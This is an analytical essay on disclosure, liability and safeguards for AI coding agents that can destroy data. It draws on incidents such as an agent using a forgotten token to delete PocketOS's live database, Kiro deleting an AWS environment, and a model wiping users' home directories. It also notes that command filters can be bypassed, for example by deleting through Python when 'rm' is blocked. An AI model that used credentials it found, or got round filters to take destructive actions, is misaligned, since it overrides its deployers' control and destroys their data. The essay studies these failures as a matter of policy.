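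This is good evidence that a disclosure changed what customers chose. The average restaurant in the sample took in about $260,000 a year, so an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year more than a B. That gave a restaurant with 89 points a strong reason to gain another point, either by cleaning the kitchen or by persuading the inspector to raise the score.

Average inspection scores rose by 5.3 percent when restaurants had to display their grades, which could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie's main evidence for cleaner kitchens was a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, and supporters often cited the 20 percent fall.

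Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced Jin and Leslie's result and then showed that it was probably wrong. Jin and Leslie had used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records to 1983–2009 and found that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994, four years before the cards. In 1994, Southern California was at the peak of the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history.

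The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which the outbreak had not affected. Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other counties of Southern California and found almost the same apparent effect, even though none of those counties had changed its grading rules. When they corrected the model and used those counties as the comparison group, the effect of the grades disappeared.

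Jin and Leslie replied that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and that the drop appeared everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had time to issue most of the cards. A single large egg ranch seemed to be the main source of the outbreak, and the industry's later reforms would have reduced salmonella across the region. The two sides now agree that Los Angeles and its neighbours had similar trends and that the original statistical model relied on a questionable assumption.

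Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue or the inspection scores, so the revenue result still stands. The rise in scores is harder to interpret than before, because the hospital data had been the main argument that lenient inspectors did not explain it. There is also some independent reason to suspect leniency. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) describes research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. However, Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study that compared infections in the city with those in the rest of the state. Grades may therefore improve health in some places, but the Los Angeles results are no longer good evidence that they do.

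An AI agent would be harder to grade than a restaurant because no public inspector visits agent vendors, and a vendor that graded itself would have the same incentive to reach an A as the restaurant with 89 points. The danger also depends on what the customer's credentials allow, so PocketOS would have learned nothing about the key in its own files from an A grade for Cursor.

### Security labels and the advantage of silence

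Labels for connected devices, such as smart speakers, describe particular practices, so they are closer to what an agent vendor might publish. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 1,371 people to imagine buying a smart speaker or light bulb. Each person considered three purchases and, for each one, saw a label with one fact about privacy or security.

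People saw more risk, and were less willing to buy, when the label showed that the company could sell their data or that the device had no access control. But the labels changed people's sense of risk more than their willingness to buy. The researchers expected even weaker effects in a shop, where buyers would also be considering the rest of the label and everything else about the product.

People may exaggerate what they would pay when a purchase is imaginary, because it costs them nothing. To make the choice seem real in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues told 180 people that they could receive a discount on a new device, and that one of their answers, picked at random, would determine the device and its price. Participants then chose repeatedly between two versions of a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector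 as the price difference changed. Under the rules they were given, exaggerating could leave them with a deal they didn't want. There was no device, and the researchers paid everyone a $10 bonus and explained the deception afterwards.

Participants would pay significantly more for almost every protection. They most valued having the company remove their identity from data it stored in the cloud. They least valued a second login step, mainly because it was inconvenient. If an agent vendor advertised frequent approval prompts as a safety feature, buyers could value them less for the same reason.

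In the second part of the study, 50 of the participants saw labels with five facts at once. They would pay more for a device with no security information than for one whose label showed poor practices. Many assumed that an unlabelled device was about as safe as others on the market. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* similarly reports that people in an experiment chose labelled devices more often than unlabelled ones, except when the label implied weak security.

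The economic theory of unravelling suggests that mandatory disclosure is unnecessary if customers treat silence as bad news. The safest company will disclose its results to stand out, the next safest will then do the same, and so on until only the worst is silent. The theory fails if customers assume that a silent company is average, because every company below average then does better by saying nothing.

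The Los Angeles data seem more favourable to the theory. Inspection scores rose by 3.9 percent in cities in the county that let restaurants decide whether to display their card, not far below the 5.3 percent where display was mandatory. But Jin and Leslie warned against reading much into this, because restaurants may have expected display to become mandatory soon and prepared for it. Revenue also rose less for an A where display was voluntary, by 3.3 percent instead of 5.7. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had not explained that display was voluntary in some cities, so restaurants that displayed no card could benefit from customers' misunderstanding.

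Agent customers have less reason to be suspicious of a vendor that publishes no safety test results, since most vendors publish none. Anthropic disclosed that its automated check missed 17 percent of overreaching actions, and a customer may conclude that a competitor that disclosed nothing is safer. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) quotes Emami-Naeini similarly recommending mandatory labels because companies that fear looking bad could opt out of voluntary ones. A mandatory figure for agents would also need a standard test, or each vendor could choose the test that made its product look best.

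### Documents written for professionals

Engineers might use detailed documents that consumers would ignore. The largest study of such documents, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024), examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and what its limitations are. Developers completed the training section most often and were much less likely to complete the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a cautious deployer would need most.

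The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then tracked their weekly downloads. Adding a card was moderately correlated with more downloads.

The experiment suggests that documentation can affect which models technical users choose, but downloads are a weak measure of whether they chose well. A fuller card might attract people by explaining how to run the model rather than by describing its risks. An effective warning might even reduce downloads by leading some people to a more suitable model. The experiment also doesn't show whether people who read about a limitation used the model more carefully.

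Evidence from inside companies is scarcer. *SAFER* (2020) studied how people in a multinational organisation chose connected devices for private and business use. It adapted questions from earlier interviews with 24 consumers, most of whom had not considered privacy or security before buying a device. Those who had looked for this information found it difficult or impossible to get. *SAFER* used its own tool to assess each device's risks instead of a prototype label. Such an assessment is closer to how a business might choose an agent, but a connected device doesn't usually have access to a company's database, as an agent might.

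No published experiment appears to have given procurement or engineering teams different system cards, or different security certifications, and recorded what they bought or which permissions they set. Such teams could respond more or less strongly than consumers do. They have more expertise and more to lose, but often one person reads the documents and another configures the agent.

### Formats proposed for AI agents

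Several groups have proposed standard documents for agents, and software can act on the disclosures in some of these documents without a person reading them first. The documents have confusingly similar names, and "agent card" refers to at least two different things.

The first kind of agent card belongs to Agent2Agent, a standard that Google released in 2025 to let agents find and use other agents. The card is a file that an agent's provider publishes online, and other agents read it to decide whether to delegate a task. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists the card's 14 fields, which include the agent's name, skills and login methods. No field is for what the agent could destroy, although a provider could mention that in the description. A provider can also sign the card digitally, but a signature shows only who published the card and that nobody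 has altered it since, not that its claims are true. The paper's search of 36.1 million internet domains found only 310 public cards, so few customers are likely to come across one yet.

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) proposes a different card for people who oversee agents inside a company. It would list the agent's owner, its connected tools, how much it can do without approval, and "evidence of least privilege", meaning proof that the agent has only the access it needs. That last field directly addresses the PocketOS problem if someone checks for keys the agent could find as well as those it was given.

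Elsayed and Jones based the card's design on 10 interviews and a survey of 370 executives. About 80 percent of the executives rated automated safeguards that block agents as critical or highly critical, and 76 percent said the same about records of what agents did. These are opinions about what would be useful, and nobody has tested whether the card changes decisions. Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

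Policy Cards (Mavračić, 2025) are files that contain rules instead of descriptions. In them, a deployer states who may do what, to which resource and under which conditions. Each rule allows an action, denies it or requires the agent to escalate it to someone else. PocketOS could have written a rule that barred its coding agent from deleting any production volume.

A program checks that a Policy Card is complete and consistent, for example that a rule doesn't expire before it begins, but it doesn't check whether the agent obeys the card. The rules are enforced only if separate software reads the card and blocks forbidden actions. The vendor would also need to tell the deployer which harmful actions are possible, or the deployer may not think to forbid them.

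The Agent Reliability Profile is the most detailed of the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for banks and other financial companies, but suggests it could work elsewhere with some changes. A Profile covers one agent as one organisation has set it up, including its model, tools and credentials. It states how independently the agent works, where it may operate, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and what controls limit it.

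A Profile has three levels of assurance:

- At Level 1, the deployer compiles the Profile from its own documents and settings, and nobody tests the agent.
- At Level 2, the deployer tests the agent in the environment where it works.
- At Level 3, an independent assessor runs those tests and signs the result.

A Level 1 Profile can show that a credential allows more than the company's policy does, but only if somebody knows about the credential. At PocketOS, a Level 2 or 3 test might have caught the agent using a forgotten key if the test had included a task that blocked the agent's usual route. The Profile also expires when the deployer adds credentials or makes certain other changes, so an old approval wouldn't automatically cover a new token.

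However, the Profile has no separate category for deletion or overwriting. It sorts actions into 12 classes, from reading data to creating other agents, and marks how easily each can be reversed. Updates to customer records come under "write internal", which the Profile treats as reversible, but overwriting those records may cause a permanent loss if there is no backup. A careful deployer could correct this using a separate field that describes whether the particular agent's actions are reversible, but the standard category might mislead someone in a hurry.

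*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates an agent's engineering quality on a scale of 0 to 7 stripes. It assesses 40 capabilities, including controls on consequential actions. Language models rate the evidence for each capability, and fixed rules convert those ratings into stripes. An agent can earn two stripes from its code and documentation alone, but to earn more it must demonstrate its safety behaviour in actual runs.

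The researchers tested the system on 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the other 12 received no level because the models' input lacked the necessary files. These low scores don't show that the agents were unsafe, because no agent could earn more than two stripes without evidence from runs.

The levels are not yet reliable enough for a buyer to compare products. The models gave the same result in 27 of 30 cases when they judged the same evidence again, but in only 11 of 22 when the researchers changed which evidence the models saw. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated the levels, so nobody knows whether an agent with four stripes would destroy less data than one with two. A single number can also hide weak limits on deletion, which a deployer most needs to know about, because an agent could offset them with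 points for good records.

The simplest format is a label on an individual tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data, lets developers label a tool with a "destructive" hint. The hint is true if the tool may delete or overwrite something and false if it only adds. If a tool can make changes and its developer leaves the hint blank, the hint defaults to true, which is the safer assumption.

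Software can use this hint just before a tool runs, for instance to ask for approval if the tool is destructive and let harmless ones proceed, which could reduce the number of prompts a person sees. But the tool's developer supplies the hint and nobody has to verify it, so the standard says software should not rely on hints from sources it doesn't trust. The hint is also the same for a tool that deletes one temporary file and a tool that deletes a database and its backups. And it covers only tools that use the protocol, so a hint on one of them would not have stopped the request that PocketOS's agent sent to Railway's API.

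| Format | What it could show about destructive actions | Who verifies it | Can software act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent agent card | Nothing specific, unless the provider adds it to the description | Nobody, though a signature confirms the publisher | Yes, when choosing an agent |
| Elsayed and Jones's agent card | Connected tools and evidence of minimal access | The company, perhaps with software that reads the agent's settings | Mainly a document for people |
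| Policy Card | Actions the deployer allows, denies or escalates | A program checks the file, not the agent's behaviour | Yes, if separate software enforces the rules |
| Agent Reliability Profile | Allowed and forbidden kinds of action, controls and test results | The deployer at Levels 1 and 2, an independent assessor at Level 3 | Yes, for inventories and policy checks |
| AgentStripes | Whether a release has controls on consequential actions | Language models, using fixed rules | Only by comparing levels or ratings |
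| Model Context Protocol hint | Whether a tool may delete or overwrite | Nobody, since the developer declares it | Yes, before the tool runs |

### Comparing the evidence

The formats that changed choices most clearly were short and appeared where people were already making a decision. The restaurant cards also had a standard design and came from someone other than the seller. Copying these features may not produce the same effect, because the studies differ in many other ways and none varied the features one at a time.

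They also measured only how customers chose where to eat, which device to buy or which model to download. PocketOS's loss depended on a later decision to store a powerful token where the agent could find it. A grade or label might lead a company to buy a safer agent and still have no influence on the engineer who creates the credentials.

| Format | Decision affected | Best evidence | Size of effect | How well it carries over to business deployers |
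|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Whether to buy software | Bakos and colleagues, 48,154 visitors to 90 companies' sites | 0.1 to 0.2 percent of shoppers opened them | Well for cheap tools bought online, poorly for negotiated contracts |
| Simplified notices | Whether to reveal personal information | Ben-Shahar and Chilton, six versions of one notice | No effect found | Uncertain, because a business has more at stake |
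| Hygiene grades | Where to eat | Jin and Leslie, 13,544 restaurants | Revenue up 5.7 percent for an A and down 1 percent for a C | Partly for choosing a vendor, poorly for setting permissions |
| Security labels | Which device to buy, and at what price | Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 180 people | A significant premium for better practices, but no label beat a bad one | Partly, since silence could also help an agent vendor |
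| Model cards | Which model to download | Liang and colleagues, new cards for 42 models | A moderate correlation with more downloads | Similar users, but downloads don't measure safe use |
| Proposed agent formats | Which agent to use, and what it may do | No test of deployers' choices | Unknown | Designed for deployers, but untested on them |

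## When does a disclosure only move the blame to the customer?

Disclosing a risk may help customers avoid a loss, and it strengthens the vendor's position if one happens anyway. A good warning can do both. If PocketOS had clicked past a screen stating that its Railway key could delete the live database, it would have had much less to complain about, but it would also have had a real chance to block the key.

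A disclosure merely moves the blame to customers if it changes neither their choices nor the expected harm, but weakens their legal claim or damages their reputation after a loss. Researchers could test both conditions by checking whether customers who received the disclosure chose different credentials or lost less data, and whether mock jurors blamed them more.

Suppose a deployer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing data worth $50,000, which is an expected annual loss of $1,000. On average, it could recover 40 percent of a loss from the vendor. The vendor then adds a general warning that changes nobody's behaviour but cuts the average recovery to 10 percent. The expected loss is still $1,000, but the deployer's share rises from $600 to $900 and the vendor's falls from $400 to $100. The vendor now has less reason to spend money on prevention, so the warning could increase the harm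 over time.

Few vendors publish the data for such a comparison, but three questions can serve as a rough substitute:

- Could the customer act on the disclosure?
- Did it arrive before the customer made the choice?
- Could the vendor have removed the risk more cheaply?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the disclosure can hardly have prevented anything. The third question is whether a disclosure was the right remedy. A warning may help some customers and still be a poor substitute for an easy fix, which is why the Third Restatement favors safer designs over warnings.

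Standard terms of service do badly on the first question. AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* compares the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. All six companies made users liable for both their inputs and the outputs, and none explained how users could meet that responsibility. Kim argues in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents* that companies are using such terms to move liability for agents to users before courts and legislators have decided who should bear it. Kim would let companies set rules for how people use their products, but would hold the companies strictly liable for harm to third parties. That might protect the car rental firms that lost their bookings better than it would protect PocketOS, which had accepted the terms.

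### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of whoever makes it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Other students, the advisers, examined the jar closely and suggested a value to an estimator. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and the estimators in one of these groups read a printed note disclosing this.

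Cain reports the full results for the 147 students in a dissertation with the same title. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
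| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators seemed to discount the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their errors were significantly larger with disclosure. Their pay also fell, but the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

The jars were a slightly awkward test because students tended to underestimate their value, so inflated advice could push a guess towards the truth. Cain and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed it and $255,394 when they had to disclose it themselves. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators again earned less with disclosure.

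The researchers suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it. They may also feel that a warning entitles them to be less scrupulous, which the researchers call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, people judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

Disclosure can put pressure on the recipient too. In another experiment, advisers with a conflict of interest recommended the worse of two dice games. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81 percent of the people who got this bad advice followed it, compared with 52 percent when the adviser didn't. Those told about the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it and implying that the adviser was corrupt.

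That discomfort probably matters little to an engineer on a settings page, since people in the experiments followed bad advice less often when they could decide in private. Moral licensing could carry over to vendors more easily. A product team that has published a warning might feel freer to release an agent with risky default settings. But the experiments tested disclosures about an adviser's motives, not a product's hazards, and none tested software companies. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, also acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. They argue that many of the experiments that found a benefit made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

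### The person who clicked "Allow"

After an accident involving an automated system, people often blame the nearest human. Elish (2016), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

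An engineer who approves an agent's command could easily be blamed for the result. The approval prompt creates a record that a named person allowed the deletion, and a company can later cite that record as proof of consent. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes requests for approval before sensitive steps as "ensuring their consent". Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* quotes an AI consultant, Kevin Williams, who expects a major court verdict to favour organisations with audit trails proving that a real person reviewed the output. Such a record may protect the deployer from its own customers by letting it blame an employee.

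Many of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a click is weak evidence that someone understood what they approved. The log could be better evidence if it preserves the exact text of the prompt, because a court can then see whether the engineer approved "delete the live database" or "python3 setup.py". It could also show that the engineer had answered 60 prompts that hour and spent two seconds on this one. Deployers should want those details in the log, because a bare list of approvals mainly helps anyone who wants to blame the person who approved the commands.

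Not everyone in the process is blameless under Elish's concept. Someone who knowingly gives an agent an account-wide token has a great deal of control over what it can destroy, much more than an engineer who sees only an unreadable command.

### Microsoft's warnings about agents in Windows

In October 2025, Microsoft announced Copilot Actions, an experimental Windows agent that can operate apps and work on a user's files. The company warned that AI models "may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs" and that malicious text in a document could make an agent leak data or install malware. The feature was off by default, and the agent had its own account with limited privileges.

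Microsoft began releasing the experimental agentic features in Windows 11 to volunteer testers in November. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*, the support page advised people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Microsoft has since softened that sentence, and the current version of the page, *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), recommends reading it and understanding the implications of enabling an agent.

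Critics asked why Microsoft was adding a feature it considered risky. Windows Latest (2025) credited Microsoft for not pretending that agents were foolproof, but objected that it still wanted to give them access to people's files and apps. Privacy Guides' *Windows Announces “Experimental Agentic Features,” Admits Potential for Prompt Injection and Malware* (2025) argued that having the feature would always be less secure than not having it. The same is true of email, so this argument can't settle whether the feature is worth the risk.

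Microsoft has a good answer to the charge of blame-shifting. The warning came before the choice, and anyone worried by it could leave the feature off. For destructive actions, though, it was less useful:

- The dangers that Microsoft named were mainly data theft and malware. It didn't mention that an agent might overwrite or delete files, although the setting gave agents permission to write to Documents, Pictures and four other personal folders.
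- At first, the only way to restrict access to those folders was to turn the whole feature off.
- Only an administrator could turn it on, but doing so enabled it for everyone who used the computer. Some of those people may never have seen the warning.

By 5 December, Microsoft let testers choose for each agent whether Windows should always allow access to the folders, ask every time or never allow it. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) links the company's clarification to growing public concern. The criticism may have helped, but Microsoft had already promised in October to add more detailed controls during the preview. The setting still covered all six folders together, so a user couldn't give an agent access to Downloads without also giving it access to Documents.

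A stronger remedy is for the operating system to limit what an agent can reach. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which limits the files and network addresses available to an agent. The agent can't change these limits to give itself more access. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reports that MXC became generally available in October. OpenAI's Codex already supports it, and Microsoft expects Claude Code to follow. MXC could have stopped the request that deleted PocketOS's data if its policy had not allowed access to Railway's address.

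MXC's existence in 2026 doesn't prove that Microsoft could have built it cheaply a year earlier. The 2025 warning and the default setting together probably protected some people. The advice to enable the feature only "if you understand the security implications" protected people least because it didn't explain those implications, and it would have been the easiest sentence to quote back at someone who lost files.

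### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Amazon's engineers use Kiro, a coding agent that the company also sells. In early 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper described at least two outages after engineers let AI tools make changes without oversight. The tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody else had to review their changes.

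Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". Amazon also said a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions, could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual action. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* agreed that a person could have made the same mistake, but pointed out that no person had made it in this case.

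There is a good case for Amazon's explanation that the role was too broad. An agent can destroy only what its permissions allow, and a deployer can change those permissions. Other Kiro customers can check their own roles for the same problem, but they would have nothing to fix if Amazon had only blamed the AI. Amazon also followed its own advice and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

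Broad permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent still had to choose it. A deployer needs to know whether Kiro is more likely than an engineer to delete an environment to fix it, and Amazon gave no figures on that. A customer who believes the problem was "not AI" may give Kiro the same role as an experienced employee, the arrangement that reportedly failed.

The "user" in Amazon's statement was an Amazon employee. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership wanted 80 percent of staff to use the tool every week and tracked adoption closely. An engineer there had some control over one role, but little over the company's targets or review rules. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the newspaper's unnamed sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". If that is right, Amazon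 could have introduced peer review before the outages rather than after them, and only the company could have required it of everyone.

No customer seems to have lost data, so there was no legal claim that Amazon's statement could weaken. The statement instead protected Kiro's reputation and harmed that of whoever had set up the role.

### The case for disclosure, and the case against mandating it

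The best argument for disclosure is that vendors don't control every safeguard. Only PocketOS could have removed the token from its files, and only a deployer can test whether its backups work. A vendor that made every agent safe for the most careless customer would have to block deletions that other customers need, such as clearing thousands of test databases each night.

Disclosure can also improve products that few customers research. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier work on health and safety disclosures, which found that any benefits came more often from companies changing their behavior than from readers changing theirs. When Anthropic publishes a miss rate of 17 percent, its engineers have a number to improve on, even if most customers never see it. Vendors may also have a selfish reason to be specific. Barry quotes Mark Khater, a Cambridge researcher who advises governments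 on AI policy. Khater expects courts to focus on what a provider knew about a system's limitations and when. A vague disclaimer would be a poor defence for a vendor that knew about a particular fault and didn't disclose it.

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against legally required disclosure in general. They say it depends on too many people, because lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and customers have to read, understand and use it. Even a short, clear notice competes with many others for a person's attention, and many people would rather get good advice than make another decision. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway because it seems cheap and attracts little opposition, so they may choose it over rules that would work better.

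Competing notices could be a worse problem for agents than for most products. If an engineer connects an agent to 20 services and each has ten caveats, the engineer has 200 to read. At one minute each, that would take more than three hours, and the list would change whenever a service did.

In other ways, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument fits deployers less well. Most people choose a mortgage only a few times in their lives, but managing credentials is part of an engineer's job. The argument is also mainly about whether disclosure helps the people who receive it, so it doesn't rule out an effect on vendors. The restaurant grades in Los Angeles show that mandatory disclosure can change what customers choose.

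Their argument applies most to long contracts and documentation, and least to a single fact shown on the page where an engineer creates a token. It also supports limiting mandatory disclosures to facts that customers can use.

### Comparing a confirmation, a credential change and a warning

An example with invented numbers may help in judging whether the vendor could have removed a risk more cheaply. A vendor's agent can delete customers' databases through an interface the vendor controls. Each customer has a 1 in 500 chance per year of losing data worth $50,000, an expected loss of $100 a year.

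The vendor could require a separate confirmation before the agent deletes any live database. This would prevent 70 percent of the expected loss. It would cost the vendor $10 per customer per year, and the delays would cost each customer another $15.

Alternatively, each customer could replace its broad credential with a narrow one. This would prevent 90 percent of the loss and take 15 minutes of an engineer's time, worth $30. The vendor can't make that change for its customers, but it could put a warning on the page where they create the credential. Writing, displaying and reading the warning would cost $1.50 per customer, of which the vendor would pay $0.50. Suppose that 17 percent of customers then make the change. That is the share of Android users who looked at an app's permissions, which is easier than replacing a credential.

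| Measure | Loss prevented per customer | Cost per customer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by the vendor | $70.00 | $25.00 | $45.00 |
| Credential change by every customer | $90.00 | $30.00 | $60.00 |
| Warning that 17 percent follow | $15.30 | $6.60 | $8.70 |

The credential change would be best if everyone made it, but the vendor can only choose between the confirmation and the warning. With these numbers, the confirmation is worth about five times as much as the warning. A vendor that published only the warning would leave its customers with losses it could have prevented more cheaply.

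The answer flips if any of three numbers changes enough:

- **Adherence.** The warning becomes the better choice if more than about 78 percent of customers follow it. Google's redesigned browser warning reached about 60 percent, so this would probably require a safe default as well as good wording.
- **The cost of delays.** If the confirmation costs each customer more than about $51 in delays instead of $15, the warning wins. That could easily be true of customers who delete databases automatically all day.
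- **The vendor's control.** If the confirmation prevents less than about 34 percent of the loss, the warning wins. Cursor might be in this position if most of the danger comes from other companies' services, whereas Railway controlled the request that deleted PocketOS's volume.

A vendor could also use both the confirmation and the warning. The confirmation reduces the average customer's expected loss to $30. If the narrow credential prevents 90 percent of that loss, it saves $27 but costs $30, so it isn't worth it for the average customer. A customer with $500,000 of data at stake would save $270 for the same $30, so the warning is still useful if it helps that customer see that the credential is worth the cost.

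A cap on damages can make the confirmation a net loss for the vendor. If the contract caps damages at $2,400, a 1 in 500 chance of paying the full cap costs the vendor at most $4.80 per customer per year. The confirmation would save it 70 percent of that, or $3.36, and cost it $10. The vendor would save money by building the confirmation only if it expected to pay for more than about 14 percent of customers' losses, and the cap keeps its share below 5 percent. The warning costs the vendor $0.50. If the warning defeated customers' claims, it would leave the vendor up to $4.30 better off per customer, even if no customer followed it.

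## What should a disclosure about destructive actions contain, and how could it be tested?

Seven kinds of information would help a deployer decide whether to buy an agent, which keys to let it access, where to keep backups and whether to allow a particular command.

| Information | Decision it informs | Who has it | Who needs it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials the agent can find or inherit | Which keys to remove, narrow or block | Only the deployer's environment reveals it | Administrator, at setup |
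| Systems and data the agent can delete or overwrite | Whether to let the agent work near live systems | The services that issued the credentials | Administrator, at setup; supervisor, before a risky command |
| Whether each loss is reversible, and for how long | Where to keep a separate backup | Services know their recovery periods, but only the deployer's environment reveals the state of its backups | Administrator, at setup; supervisor, before a risky command |
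| Which limits are enforced and which are only instructions | Which restrictions the deployer has to add | The vendor, for its own product | Buyer, before purchase; administrator, at setup |
| Known failures, with conditions, counts and denominators | Which settings to avoid | The vendor and the model maker | Buyer, before purchase; administrator, at setup and after new failures |
| Residual risk with safeguards on | Whether to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it | The vendor, from tests and usage records | Buyer, before purchase |
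| What changes when a default changes | Whether to keep the old setting | The vendor | Administrator, before the change |

An agent inherits a credential when it runs in a session where the user has already logged in to a service. The supervisor is the person who watches the agent work and answers its prompts. In a small company, one person may be the buyer, administrator and supervisor, but the timing of disclosures still matters, because buyers can't check keys on a machine where they haven't yet installed the agent, and supervisors in the middle of a task are unlikely to reorganise the company's backups.

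Software can already determine some of what a supervisor needs to know about a command. Before a command that could discard unsaved work can run, the automated check in Anthropic's auto mode receives a list of files with changes not yet in version control. An approval prompt could use the same list to show the supervisor "This discards changes to 14 files".

### Making each item specific enough to use

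A deployer needs to know whether data can be recovered and how long recovery takes. Crane wants cloud providers to publish commitments on recovery times, because PocketOS spent more than 30 hours not knowing whether it would get its data back. A company that can survive an hour without its bookings but not a weekend would need a separate backup, even if the provider could eventually restore everything.

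Vendors also need more than two labels for limits, because a limit that software enforces can have gaps. Zhong and colleagues compared sandboxing in six coding agents. A sandbox is a software boundary that restricts which files a command can touch. Users had to switch on the sandbox in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot. Codex and Cursor had theirs on by default, but could ask the user to rerun a failed command outside it. OpenCode had no sandbox.

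Filters that block particular commands have a different gap. If a filter blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, an agent can still delete the file with Python. A vendor should therefore label each limit as enforced, enforced with a named exception, or only an instruction.

The conditions that lead to a known failure are often easier to find than the number of times it has happened. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, wrote that GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files, "most commonly" when they gave Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model tried to define a temporary directory using the setting that stores the location of the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake.

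Deployers could respond to that explanation by turning the sandbox on. But Sottiaux described the evidence only as "a handful of reports", so deployers couldn't tell how common the problem was or how many deletions happened under other conditions. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* paraphrased his "most commonly" as "almost always". A count such as "9 of 11 reports" would have made that change less likely.

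A rate also needs a denominator that customers can relate to their own use. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that some unwanted behaviour, aimed at finishing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in a session. If a session had 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01 percent chance of the behaviour, about 2 percent of sessions would include it. The true share could be far lower, especially if the behaviour was concentrated in a few sessions. Customers wouldn't have to guess if vendors reported a rate per session.

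### Joining the vendor's facts to the customer's

An agent vendor doesn't know which keys are on a customer's machine, and the customer may not know either. Hsu and colleagues note that even the teams that deploy agents don't always fully measure their reach. A scan at setup could combine what each side knows:

1. Software with the same privileges as the agent searches the files, settings and saved logins that the agent could read.
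2. For each key, the software asks the service that issued it what the key allows, without using the key to change anything.
3. The administrator marks which systems are live.
4. The software adds the vendor's facts about limits and failures, then shows the administrator any key that could destroy live data.

The second step is the hardest because it depends on other companies. Railway and every other service would have to let software look up a token's permissions. Where a service doesn't offer this, the screen should show "permissions unknown". A blank could mislead people, since many buyers in the study of device labels assumed that a product with no security information was about average.

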